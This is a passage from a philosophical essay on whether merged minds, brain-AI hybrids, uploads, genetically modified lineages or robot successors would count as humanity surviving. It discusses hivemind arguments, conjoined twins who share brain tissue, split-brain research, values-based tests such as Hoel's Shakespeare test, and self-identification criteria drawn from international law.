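With eight billion people, far more would cancel out. If five billion wanted something and three billion wanted the opposite just as strongly, simple averaging would leave the merged mind wanting it a quarter as much as each of the five billion did. The mind would mostly keep what nearly everyone shares, such as fear of pain and fondness for children. All the memories might survive, but the mind would need about 250 years to recall each life for one second. Ann could truthfully say before the merger that all her memories would survive, but she would make up only one part in eight billion of the merged mind.

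We can reasonably doubt whether anyone's intuitions about such a mind are worth much. The philosopher Grant Gillett objected that even the fusion of two people is hard to imagine. Parfit (1987) agreed that some bizarre examples remove the natural facts our concepts depend on, but replied that he used these cases to show what people believe about themselves.

### In favor of the hivemind

Some philosophers would welcome a merger. Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, distinguish a broad sense of "hivemind" from a narrow one. In the broad sense, individuals together form an additional agent with some moral significance, as couples, teams and companies arguably do already. In the narrow sense, the individuals have dissolved into the collective, have no moral value of their own and cannot be recovered.

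Danaher and Petersen place groups on two scales. Rational unity is the sharing of beliefs, intentions and deliberation, and phenomenological unity is the sharing of experience. A well-run company has a lot of rational unity and almost no phenomenological unity. They expect technology to raise both through a series of changes that people will like. For example, a wife at a dull party might silently ask her husband to get her out of it. Later, a grandmother might watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes, and eventually people might share emotions directly. Each change could be reasonable by present values even if the final result is radically different.

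They offer several reasons to want a merger. Lovers and friends always find some barrier between them, and a merger would remove it. Modern science already needs teams so large that no member understands a whole paper. Individualism encourages self-serving bias, which a unified mind would not have. People also find meaning in belonging to something larger than themselves, and a collective can outlive its members.

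The argument from science supports closer cooperation, which people could achieve by sharing signals while remaining separate. The argument about bias is weaker, because altruism is concern for others, and a mind that had absorbed everyone would have no others to care about. If there were several merged minds, each could be as selfish as a person, and Lyreskog and colleagues note that collective minds might well be partial. Danaher and Petersen reply to critics that intimacy may not require separateness, but someone who wants to know a spouse better usually wants the spouse to remain a distinct person.

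Christine Korsgaard and Tim Christie argue that individuality is not easy to give up. Korsgaard holds that the impulses in one body must be combined into one plan of action because the body can do only one thing at a time. Christie adds that humans are separate organisms, unlike bees in a hive. Danaher and Petersen reply, convincingly, that both philosophers describe limits that technology might remove.

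They insist that nobody should join without consent and advise people to try moderate degrees of merging before doing anything irreversible. They also concede that dissolving one's individuality resembles voluntary euthanasia or suicide, although parts of the person, including some of their sentience, would continue inside the hivemind. This concession matters more for a survival guarantee than the benefits do. People may be entitled to choose such an end, but it would not count as survival even if everyone consented.

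### Counting minds in a network

It is also hard to tell when a group has become one thinker. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of joint action, each participant must intend that they act together, and all must know this. Lyreskog and colleagues point to an experiment that does not fit this account. Three monkeys with linked brain interfaces steered a marker through three dimensions to earn a treat. Each controlled only two dimensions, so none could do it alone. They succeeded although none knew that the others existed.

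Lyreskog and colleagues tentatively suggest tying responsibility to reversibility. If nobody can separate a merged mind, we have to treat it as one individual, and if its members can separate again, they may share responsibility for what it did. This is a sensible rule for a court, but it does not establish how many minds there are during the merger. Even if a surgeon can divide a brain in two, it does not follow that two people were there before the operation.

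Conjoined twins who share brain tissue offer more direct evidence. Tatiana and Krista Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of neural tissue connects one girl's thalamus, a relay station for the senses, to the other's. When Tatiana had an injection eight hours after birth, Krista flinched, according to Grierson, in *What does the future hold for the Twins Who Share a Brain?*

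*A Case of Shared Consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) collects the other observations. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can report what Krista's eyes see. Krista tastes what Tatiana eats and tries to stop her from having ketchup. Each can move some of the other's limbs. When Tatiana hurt herself sledging, Krista said she had felt it but it did not hurt her. Yet the twins have different personalities, sometimes fight, and can sleep at different times.

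Cochrane all but rules out a single consciousness, so either the twins literally share some experiences or each has her own copy. No available test can distinguish these possibilities, since the twins would say and do the same things either way. He argues that they share experiences because conscious content occurs where the brain processes it. Much of the processing of a pain in Krista's arm happens once, in Krista's brain, before anything crosses the bridge, so he thinks this part of the pain is most likely a single experience that belongs to both girls. If he is right, people can share experiences without becoming one person.

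Cochrane found no thorough scientific report on the twins and had to rely mainly on television documentaries and newspaper articles. The twins' brains have grown around the bridge between them since before birth, so two adults who linked their brains might have a very different experience.

Split-brain patients raise the opposite question, whether one person can become two. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibers connecting the halves of the brain. A patient holding a comb in the left hand may then be unable to name it, because the speaking half of the brain receives no signal from that hand. The patient will still use the comb correctly when asked. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* reports new tests on adult patients one to six years after surgery. Every patient with a complete cut showed this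 kind of disconnection, but one man whose surgeon had to stop about a centimeter short showed none.

*New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that his brain activity also looked normal, and the researchers suspect that his brain had rerouted its signals through the remaining fibers. A small connection may therefore be enough to keep a mind whole, so brains might not need an enormous one to fuse. But this is a single patient, and the two halves of his brain had worked together for years before the operation. The twins' brains also share a small connection, yet they have remained two people, so the history of the connected parts probably matters as well as the size of the connection.

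There may not always be a definite number of minds. If Tatiana's sight and Krista's sense of touch were each unified with the same shared pain but not with each other, their experiences would form neither one complete stream of consciousness nor two fully separate ones. A population could spend a long time in that state before its minds fully merged.

### A shrinking human share

When people merge with AI, a guarantor can easily count them but may not know whether they are still in charge. Suppose a woman's brain and an artificial part start out doing equal amounts of thinking. If her brain's output stays constant while the artificial part's doubles every year, the human share of the thinking after *n* years is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ).

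| Years | Biological part | Artificial part | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 3% |
| 7 | 1 | 128 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | just under 0.1% |

In absolute terms, the woman thinks as much in year ten as she did at the start. Share of processing is a poor measure of whether the pair is still human. A weather forecaster's computer does far more arithmetic than the forecaster, but nobody concludes that the forecaster is mostly machine. The cerebellum holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, but someone who loses it mainly has trouble with movement and is still the same person.

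Control over decisions seems more relevant. The woman could do 0.1 percent of the thinking and still make the final decisions, as a judge with a large staff does. But if each part settles 100 questions a day at the start and the number grows in proportion to its processing, the artificial part settles 102,400 a day by year ten. She cannot review them all, so she depends on the artificial part to choose which ones she sees. A more informative measure would be how often she prevails in important disagreements. Even this measure fails if the artificial part has changed what she wants, because then there are no disagreements to count.

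The origin of her goals therefore matters too. Lyreskog and colleagues warn that interfaces might induce desires or intentions whose source is unclear. Outside influence alone cannot disqualify her, since everyone picks up goals from parents and advertisements. Goals of human origin are not sufficient for survival either. If the woman died and the artificial part spent a thousand years carrying out her plans, she would not have survived.

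Control is the best of these measures, provided someone can check that her wishes are her own. She could disconnect for a month each year and then say whether she still endorsed what she and the artificial part had been doing together. This check works only while she can manage without the artificial part, so that ability is worth preserving.

Even if she had no control over the system at all, she would still be a living human being. Her survival is in danger when someone decides that the biological part is no longer worth keeping. From year seven, that part does less than 1 percent of the thinking, so a rule that allowed any 1 percent change in processing would allow its removal. The system might then carry on almost exactly as before, still using her name, but it would no longer contain a human being.

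### The merged mind under each criterion

Biological descent seems to support counting a merged mind as surviving humanity, because its bodies are human and can have children. But if the network links each baby's brain to the others at birth, the child never becomes a separate person. After about a century, the human lineage would be intact, but none of its living bodies would ever have belonged to a separate person.

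A merger could also satisfy a gradualness criterion, whether everyone deepened the connection slowly or 1 percent of people joined each year. But the usual safeguards would weaken as more people joined, because fewer would remain outside to notice a fault, and those inside might be unable to form a separate opinion about it.

If the memories survive, every original person is psychologically continuous with the merged mind, although hardly anyone's character survives. The merged mind could not live as a society or bring up new minds within one, which seemed necessary for uploads to continue humanity.

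If all humans merged into a single mind, it might keep many human values, but loyalty, generosity and fairness need at least two people. The mind might sincerely call itself human, but no one else would be left to judge that claim, and whoever designed the network that joined them might have chosen what it would say.

### Whether humanity has to be plural

A criterion could deal with these difficulties by requiring plurality, meaning that humanity survives only if there are separate people who can have relationships with one another.

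Much of human life supports this condition, since falling in love, keeping a promise, losing an argument and forgiving a brother all take more than one person. The dictionary also defines humanity as a collection of people. The condition is also practical, because separate people can catch one another's mistakes, which a single mind would have nobody else to point out.

But suppose a plague kills everyone except one woman. Most people would say that humanity survives until she dies, so one person seems to be enough for humanity to survive. Danaher and Petersen would add that putting the individual at the center of morality is a fairly recent and local habit. Ancient Greek societies gave priority to the family and the state, and many Buddhists deny that there is a lasting self. They also suggest that a merged mind could be a larger individual that has much of what we now value in individuals.

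The cultural examples do not show that humanity can exist without plurality. A Buddhist monastery has many monks, who can teach, annoy and look after one another whatever they believe about the self. The last woman is a harder case, but she shows only that humanity can exist without plurality for a while. Few people would think a guarantee of human survival had been kept if she were the only survivor.

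Plurality therefore works better as a condition on the population that a guarantee protects than as a test of whether a particular being is human. A merged mind could be human and deserve protection without being enough, by itself, for humanity to have survived. If a million people fused and eight billion did not, there would still be many separate minds and the condition would be met. If plurality were lost, a merged mind might restore it later by dividing or by letting children grow up unlinked.

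The condition does restrict liberty. The first million people could fuse without affecting anyone's guarantee, but if almost everyone followed them, a guarantor would eventually have to refuse the last few, even though the others had been allowed to do the same thing.

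## Recognizably human values

Under a values criterion, successors of any kind count as humanity if what they care about is recognizably human. A merged mind, for example, would have nobody to be loyal to or forgive. Anyone who refuses to call it human for that reason is judging it by what it can care about.

"Values" can mean several things that need not go together. Moral principles are rules such as keeping promises and not killing the innocent. Emotions and attachments include grief, jealousy, homesickness and love for one's children. Cultural understanding is the ability to see why the people in a human story act as they do. The Aztecs sacrificed captives to their gods, which almost everyone now condemns, but they mourned their dead and loved their children. A historian can understand the sacrifices without approving of them, and a machine might follow every moral rule we would endorse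 without feeling any emotion.

### The case for the criterion

Suppose the main change in the modified lineage is that parents no longer mind when their children die. These people could still pass tests of descent, gradualness and cultural continuity, because they descend from us, they changed slowly, and each generation taught the next. Someone who still feels that humanity has been lost is describing normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have. A values criterion lets a guarantor specify what successors ought to have.

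Even some people who would accept nonhuman successors set conditions on what those successors care about. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying he would be willing to sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, hopes for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it rule in humanity's place.

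These are tests of good values, which need not be human, since an intelligence could be wise and kind without having anything like a family or a sense of humor. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2022), in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, argues that being human has a moral worth of its own, apart from happiness. His example is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where drugs keep everyone content but people have lost human relationships and ways of living.

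Hoel also argues that we cannot make moral judgments about a future that is too alien. He asks what murder would mean to a planet-wide mind, or to a digital being that can copy itself without limit. But if our ethics does not apply to such beings, we cannot call their world a horror either, and Hoel does so repeatedly. His first argument does not have this problem.

### The Shakespeare test

Hoel admits that "human" is subjective and offers the Shakespeare test to make it a little less so. A future civilization passes if it still reflects aspects of Shakespeare's work and its members can still appreciate that work. Hoel reasons that if Shakespeare had become obsolete, relations between parents and children, or lovers and enemies, must have changed beyond recognition. He thinks that people who had settled the galaxy or abolished disease could still pass, and even people who never died, since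 *A Midsummer Night's Dream* is full of immortals.

Hoel expects heavy genetic editing to fail the test, based on the theory of how altruism evolves. In the standard model, a gene for altruism spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the altruist and recipient are related, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the altruist. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so a gene that reduces its bearer's reproductive success by one unit spreads if it raises a sibling's by more than two. Following the biologist E. O. Wilson, Hoel adds a term for benefits to the wider group, *Be*, so the condition becomes *rb* + *Be* > *c*. He expects parents designing a child to consider *c* but ignore *Be*, because most of the group's benefit goes to other people's children. In his view, they would choose intelligence over empathy and sex appeal over warmth, and their descendants would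 despise the rest of us, including Shakespeare.

Hoel acknowledges that biologists disagree about selection between groups. Parents also have a selfish reason to want kind children, since they have to live with them. The modified lineage could pass or fail depending on which emotions had changed. People without jealousy would find *Othello* puzzling but might still weep at *King Lear*. *King Lear* would make no sense to people who no longer loved their parents or children.

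The uploaded population would pass easily if the uploads are conscious, since some of them would have been to the theater the year before. Hoel holds that if they are not conscious, they cannot appreciate anything, whatever they say. He compares such a system to a wall spray-painted with "I LOVE SHAKESPEARE". He relies partly on John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Fewer than 18 percent of philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey thought the room understands Chinese, but this is weak evidence about uploads, because a man with a rulebook is very unlike a working copy of a brain.

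A merged mind would pass one part of the test and fail the other. It would remember every performance anyone had ever seen, and might admire the plays more than any critic. But a world with one inhabitant has no lovers, rivals or ungrateful daughters, so nothing in it would resemble what the plays are about. Hoel thinks a merger might look like the murder of billions.

Shakespeare is an awkward choice for a test of humanity, since most people who ever lived never heard of him. In *Shakespeare in the Bush* (1966), the anthropologist Laura Bohannan described telling the story of *Hamlet* to elders of the Tiv people of West Africa. They thought Hamlet's uncle had done well to marry his brother's widow so quickly, and they did not believe in ghosts. Although they rejected many of the play's moral assumptions, they followed the story with interest, easily recognized a family quarrel, and argued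 about everyone's motives. The test therefore measures attachments and cultural understanding much better than it measures moral principles.

That may be an advantage, because some of what is recognizably human is bad. Hoel concedes that his preferred future could include racism, religious wars and even another holocaust. One reader commented on the essay that human short-sightedness is destroying the systems that keep us alive, so the best way to save humanity might be to make it less human. A guarantor can avoid protecting our vices by requiring only that successors be able to understand them, as people who have never killed anyone can understand *Macbeth*.

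### Moral character and personal identity

Psychologists have found that people treat moral character as central to who someone is. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies with American participants. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, who receives new brain tissue after a car crash in 2049. In one version the operation leaves his mind unchanged, and in each of the others he loses one mental capacity. Participants rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

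| What Jim lost | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| Ability to recognize objects | 2.7 |
| All desires | 3.7 |
| Memories of his life | 3.7 |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 |

On average, people leaned toward saying that the patient was no longer Jim only when he had lost his conscience.

In another study, 209 people rated, from 0 to 100 percent, how much a person would be changed by a pill that removed a single trait. Moral traits averaged 61 percent, personality traits 52 percent and memories 39 percent. Among the memories, cherished times with parents scored 53 percent and time spent commuting scored 22. In a more ordinary case, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years. On average, they thought moral changes altered his true self by 62 percent and memory changes by 36 percent. Moral traits also ranked first in studies about souls and reincarnation.

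*Essential moral self remains unchallenged* (Feldman and Wong, 2025) reports a successful replication. Real illness seems to have a similar effect. According to *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, Strohminger and Nichols later studied how relatives saw patients with dementia and other neurodegenerative diseases. *Putting your money where your self is* reports that moral changes in these patients strongly affected whether their identity seemed to have changed.

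Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected that participants were judging similarity, not identity. People often say "he's a different person now" about someone who is plainly the same man. Joshua Knobe, in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, gives the example of Phineas Gage, the railroad foreman whose character changed after an iron rod went through his skull. No bank teller would have refused Gage money on the grounds that he was no longer Phineas.

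Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tried to answer the objection by asking about obligations. They had 290 Americans imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them. If nothing else had changed, 76 percent said the patient with their loved one's brain was the real one. The figure was 63 percent if both patients had lost their memories and 51 percent if both had lost their consciences. Participants then learned there was medicine for only one patient. More chose to save neither when the patients had lost their consciences than when they had lost their memories.

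Everett and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were judging something like identity, since we have special duties to particular people that continue when those people change. But the patients without consciences showed no reaction when the scientist threatened to torture people they had once cared about, so participants may have refused to save these patients because they seemed dangerous.

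Even if people judge identity by moral character, this does not easily extend from one man to a species. We can compare Jim with a single earlier self, but humanity has always included both saints and people with no conscience. Jim is also still a human being after his operation, whether or not he is still Jim. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that we track moral traits because they show who will make a good partner. If so, our reactions to successors might reflect whether we would trust them, not whether they are humanity.

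People also tend to think that a person's true self is good. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, found that people see a change for the better as closer to someone's true self than a change for the worse. A 2025 replication found the same effect at about half the size. Strohminger and colleagues (2017) describe the tendency as stable across cultures, and Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* notes that people see many nonhuman things as essentially good too. If people think of humanity the same way, they will see kinder descendants as fulfilling it and crueler ones as ending it, even though cruelty has been part of human life throughout history.

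### Strict and loose tests

It is hard to write a list of human values that includes all humans. Aristotle defended slavery, and Romans left unwanted babies outdoors to die. A test that excluded successors who enslave one another would also exclude many of the civilizations from which we inherited our laws and literature. A test written by Aristotle might have excluded us. But a test that only required successors to care for their young and help their companions would be too broad, because wolves do both.

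Suppose a panel lists ten values, and 90 percent of past human societies held each one, independently of the others. If successors must share all ten to count as human, the test would exclude most of those societies too, since only 35 percent held all ten. If one value is enough, practically every society passes, but so does almost anything else that lives in groups. If any seven are enough, about 99 percent of human societies pass, while an alien species with an even chance of sharing each value has only a 17 percent chance of passing. These figures are only illustrative, since real values are not independent, but they show that a test can allow for a lot of human variety without accepting everyone.

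The choice of values matters as much as the threshold. Science Trends' *Do Moral Beliefs Shape Personalities in Adults and Adolescents* describes research in which adults and pre-adolescents saw widely shared moral beliefs as more central to identity than controversial ones. A list of values for the whole species should therefore probably include the belief that hitting people is wrong and leave out most political beliefs. Attachments are an even better choice because they seem to vary less than principles. Cicero owned slaves, which most people now consider wrong, but modern readers can easily understand the grief in his letters about the death of his daughter Tullia.

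### Whether drift is a loss

Robin Hanson, the economist who imagined an economy run by emulations, thinks it unreasonable to expect descendants to keep our values. Foragers would have disliked much of what farmers valued, and farmers would dislike much of what we value. No generation has controlled the values of its distant descendants, and Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is a fear of change that would apply to any distant future. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argued that people who live alongside more capable beings should care more about sharing a system of law that protects everyone than about sharing those beings' values. However, he has since warned that modern cultures may be drifting toward habits that undermine their own survival.

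Yudkowsky's *Value Is Fragile* (2009) explains why drift might be disastrous. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom. It might work out which single experience was best and repeat it until the end of time. Losing that one value would remove almost everything we would find worthwhile about the future. This mind would still pass the rule that requires seven values out of ten, because it would have nine.

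Hanson's and Yudkowsky's arguments concern different situations. Hanson's examples come from societies in which many people with different aims constrained one another, so no single mistake about values could dominate. Yudkowsky describes a mind with enough power to reshape everything around one goal. A village whose people never felt bored would probably be dull, but it would still have good harvests.

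The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses both positions in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). He finds parts of Hanson's critique unconvincing, but thinks Hanson is right to be uneasy about how much control some people want over the values of the future. He then applies the argument about fragility to humans. If extreme power in the service of slightly wrong values leads to a worthless future, then people should also fear a future controlled by another person, even their own child, because no two people would have exactly the same values even after long reflection.

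Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has to accept that value is less fragile than Yudkowsky suggests, at least among humans. If the conclusion is right, "human values" can't serve as a single standard for judging AI. Carlsmith does not infer that AI is safe, since an AI's values might be much further from ours than one person's are from another's.

A guarantor needs a less demanding standard than the best possible future. People who shared most of our values but made poor use of the galaxy would still be humanity. Yudkowsky's example shows, however, that a checklist is a bad way to recognize them. A being that repeated one moment forever would seem inhuman to almost anyone, however many items it matched, so judges should look at how successors live.

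### Successors made by imitation

If values are enough, the successors need not descend from us. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose building such successors if climate change or an incurable virus is about to make the Earth uninhabitable for people. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn to impersonate her dying daughter. Some humanoid robots would likewise observe particular people and imitate their voices, tastes and affections. Engineers would supply memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, without scanning any brains. Other robots would not be modeled on anyone in particular and would start from average human psychology.

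Lavazza and Vilaça would give all the robots some common traits, probably including rationality, an aversion to harming others and a tendency to appreciate what humans appreciate. They expect the robots would not be conscious as we are, but think the robots would preserve part of humanity's value. The robots could behave morally without moral feelings, and might eventually restart biological life and guide it toward conscious beings like us.

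In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (Erler, 2024), the philosopher Alexandre Erler doubts that the achievements or friendships of unconscious successors would be worth much if nobody experienced them. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if we wrote great books in that state that nobody was ever conscious of reading. He grants that if mental states are purely functional, we might be psychologically continuous with unconscious machines and so, paradoxically, survive our own extinction. But he thinks the proposal to create AI successors would be much stronger if they were conscious, and that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction.

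Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that people can do both and treat the robots as an insurance policy. They also suggest hybrids that combine electronics with brain organoids, which are small brain models grown from human cells. Such hybrids might be more likely to be conscious, but nobody knows how to confirm it. Erler's objection is convincing for attachments in particular, because a robot that feels nothing could say goodnight to its children without loving them.

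Walter Glannon, another critic, asked whether creating such beings could produce any value and whether they would be categorically different from us. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça answer the second question partly by citing a study by Mei and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT-4 a personality inventory and games that measure trust, fairness, cooperation and attitudes to risk. Its behavior closely resembled that of randomly chosen people from many countries. Glannon also wondered whether successors that always chose rightly would lack the human freedom to go wrong. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that the robots would be fallible, because they would need freedom to cope with an unpredictable world.

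Choosing only our best traits would also make our descendants less recognizably human. Lavazza and Vilaça themselves call imperfection and unpredictability typical of our species. A society of robots without selfishness or aggression might be admirable, but it would have no villains like Iago and few quarrels over inheritance, so it would resemble the world of Shakespeare's plays less than any human town does.

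### AI systems that know our culture

Today's language models pass many tests of cultural understanding. They have learned from a vast amount of human writing, and they can explain why Hamlet delays or why a joke at a funeral might be kind. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* argues that the way to teach machines human values is to have them learn from human data, so that nobody has to list everything people care about.

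Knowing what people value is different from valuing it. A con man has to understand affection to exploit it, and an AI could predict what would upset a widow without minding whether she was upset. Behavior over a long period is better evidence than answers to questions, particularly behavior when being kind requires a sacrifice. But Mei and colleagues' games could not show whether the model cared about the other players. An AI that replaced us could therefore meet a criterion that requires only cultural understanding, just as it could meet one based on cultural transmission.

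Suppose, though, that an AI is conscious, loves others of its kind and is moved by *King Lear*. If values were the only criterion, it would count as humanity. *Why I am not a successionist*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, explains why many people would still reject that conclusion. The post compares humanity to the writer's own family, which the writer would not let smarter, kinder and happier strangers replace. It admits that this preference comes from biology and does not claim that only biological beings have value. Someone can hold this preference and still agree that the AI deserves protection.

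*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, another LessWrong post, warns that people who name the property that determines value open themselves to replacement by something with more of it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to maximize value, but less of a problem for a criterion with a threshold, which beings either meet or do not. Under such a criterion, a being with twice our capacity for friendship is no more human than we are. However, a threshold does not protect us from replacement by something that merely meets it, so shared values are not enough for a guarantee that people expect to protect their own descendants.

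The table shows how each version of the criterion applies to the cases. Cultural understanding here means an ability that outsiders can test, and does not include Hoel's requirement of consciousness.

| Case | Shared moral principles | Shared emotions and attachments | Cultural understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generations | Counts unless the test is strict | Counts | Counts |
| Uploaded population | Counts | Counts if conscious | Counts |
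| Merged mind | Does not count if the principles require other people | Does not count if the attachments require other people | Counts |
| Modified lineage | Counts if its principles stay close to ours | Depends on which emotions changed | Counts if it can follow our stories |
| Robots made by imitation | Counts if behavior is enough | Does not count unless conscious | Counts |
| Unrelated AI trained on human writing | Counts if it acts on the principles it has learned | Does not count unless it is conscious and cares about others | Counts |

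### Who judges, and when

People are poor judges of which values are essential to humanity, because they favor their own. The 2025 replication of Newman and colleagues' work found that both liberals and conservatives saw a change as closer to someone's true self if it matched their own moral and political views, according to Peer Community in Registered Reports. A panel drawn from either group would probably treat its own values as part of human nature and its opponents' values as a corruption of it.

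Lavazza and Vilaça would let a machine learning system choose the traits, because they think voters could never agree and a well-trained algorithm might avoid experts' biases. People could vote on whether to rely on it. But someone has to choose the examples that teach the system which traits are good, and people who disagree about human nature will disagree about the examples. A large panel from many cultures, in which most factions must agree, would at least make the disagreement visible.

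It is harder to decide which generation should judge, and when. If each generation judges its own children, nearly every change will pass, because the standard shifts too. If people from 2026 judge, their first impressions may be too harsh. A villager from 1400 who arrived in Amsterdam today might see only godlessness and indecent clothing. After a year with a local family, she would recognize their worry over a sick child and their arguments about money. Judges should therefore live among the successors before deciding.

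Judges from our own time could make this comparison with the uploads during the year of scanning, when people who still had bodies could talk to friends who no longer did. They could not make it with the modified lineage, because by its 400th generation there might be nobody left with emotions like ours. Anyone making the comparison then would have to learn about us from books, which may be hard to understand by that time, since most readers already need footnotes for Shakespeare, who died only about four centuries ago.

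## Self-identification and recognition by others

Under a self-identification criterion, successors count as humanity if they regard themselves as human and regard human history as their own. People living in 2026 cannot ask the 400th generation of a modified lineage how its members see themselves, but that generation's contemporaries could.

Regarding a history as one's own takes more than knowing it. A German Egyptologist may know far more about the pharaohs than a bus driver in Cairo does, but the driver is more likely to be proud of the pyramids. Successors who met this condition would talk about the moon landing as something "we" did and would feel ashamed of the slave trade. Frick's generations, who have never heard of the people before them, could call themselves human but would have no human history to claim. Since they are plainly human, the condition cannot be strictly necessary.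 The criterion also has to apply to populations rather than to each individual, because babies cannot regard any history as their own.

### Three points of view

People alive now can also judge the successors in advance, from a description, and unmodified humans who live beside them can judge from knowing them. Suppose that by 2400 most people have heavily edited genes and 50 million have refused editing. The majority might call themselves human without hesitation, while readers in 2026 would find the description horrifying and the 50 million would disagree among themselves.

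Present people know best what they meant when they accepted the guarantee, but they know the least about the successors. The successors know what their own lives are like, but if being counted as humanity brings protection, they have an interest in the answer. Their neighbors can compare the successors' way of life with their own, but may be competing with them for land and votes. For example, the people we call Byzantines called themselves Romans for about a thousand years, while Western Europeans often called them Greeks. Western rulers who claimed the title of Roman emperor had an interest in calling them Greeks, because the Byzantine emperor claimed the same title.

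Psychologists have found that people sometimes see others as less than fully human. *Human or Robot?* (Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary, 2019) found that people saw users of a product as more like robots when it raised their mental abilities above normal, but not when it restored an ability they had lost. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily and colleagues, 2015) asked Americans to place groups on a scale illustrated with a drawing of an ape gradually becoming a modern human. On average, the participants placed Muslims and Arabs noticeably lower than Americans. If people rate their own contemporaries this way, their opinion of the modified lineage would be weak evidence of whether it is human.

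Outsiders can also be willing to attribute minds to things unlike themselves. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 Americans and found that about two-thirds thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT had conscious experience. People who used it more attributed more conscious experience to it. Thinking that a machine may be conscious is different from thinking it is human, but the result suggests that familiarity alone could soften outsiders' opinions of transformed descendants.

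Savulescu imagines us discovering that half of the people we know are made of silicon. He expects that we would not much mind, and concludes that species membership has no moral importance. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that the everyday idea of a human being is older than the science of biology and that we would simply apply it to both halves. Grau's reading seems right, but the silicon people had gone to school with everyone else and had always passed as human, an advantage most successors would lack. We might accept newly arrived silicon people less readily.

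### How peoples persist

The best argument for self-identification comes from the history of peoples. Poland had no state between 1795 and 1918, because Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided its territory. The Poles survived as a people largely because millions of them went on thinking of themselves as Polish and taught their children to do the same. The Etruscans probably have many living descendants in Italy, but over several generations they became Romans, and eventually nobody identified as Etruscan. If humanity is like a people, its survival may depend on whether anyone still identifies with it.

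There is also a moral argument for considering how descendants identify themselves. Powerful groups have often decided that other people were not fully human, usually when they wanted to take something from those people. Bernard Williams, whom Grau quotes, observed that oppressed human groups come of age "when they speak for themselves", which other animals will never do. Uploads and edited descendants could speak for themselves, so it would be arrogant to decide what they are without asking them.

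International law gives self-identification a formal role. In 1989 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency that sets labor standards, adopted the *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* (Convention 169), partly to remove the assimilationist aims of its earlier standards. Article 1 makes self-identification as indigenous or tribal "a fundamental criterion" for deciding which groups the convention covers.

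The same article sets other conditions, so the convention does not cover a group on the basis of self-identification alone. An indigenous people must descend from the inhabitants of the country, or of a region the country belongs to, at the time of conquest, colonization or the drawing of present borders. It must also retain some of its own social, economic, cultural and political institutions. A tribal people need not have this descent, but its social, cultural and economic conditions must set it apart from the rest of the nation, and its own customs or special laws must at least partly regulate its status.

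The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, is not legally binding and does not define "indigenous". Article 33 gives indigenous peoples the right to determine their own identity or membership according to their customs and traditions. Article 9 gives peoples and individuals the right to belong to an indigenous community or nation according to its traditions and customs, so an individual cannot join just by claiming to belong.

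The analogy with successors is useful but limited. Both texts concern who holds certain rights, usually against a state, and neither gives a test of whether a people has survived. If a government wrongly accepts a group as indigenous, the mistake may cost some land or money, whereas a guarantor who wrongly accepts a population of successors may fail to notice that humanity is extinct. The groups the convention protects are usually weaker than the state they live in, while successors might be much stronger than anyone who questioned their claim. Successors might also have been designed to identify as human, whereas nobody designed the Sami, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, to identify as Sami.

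### Being remembered

The opinions of people ten thousand years from now might matter to people today because we want successors who will think about us and our work. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, considers this desire reasonable and decent, while arguing that from an impersonal standpoint it makes no difference exactly when humanity disappears. Our dismay at the thought of imminent extinction is like that of someone who had planned to have children and finds out that it is impossible.

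Handfield, in *A good exit*, turns this idea into a small model. If there are *n* generations in all, the well-being of generation *i* is

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

where *p* stands for private goods, which the generation produces and enjoys itself, and *s* for shared goods, which it gets from later generations that carry on its projects. Suppose a generation's private goods are worth 60 and each of the next five generations adds 4 by continuing its work. Its total is 80. If the next five generations take no interest in that work, the total is 60, exactly what it would have been if nobody had come afterward. If they smash its sculptures and repeal its best laws, and each of them subtracts 2, the total falls to 50. As far as its own well-being goes, the generation would have been better off as the last one.

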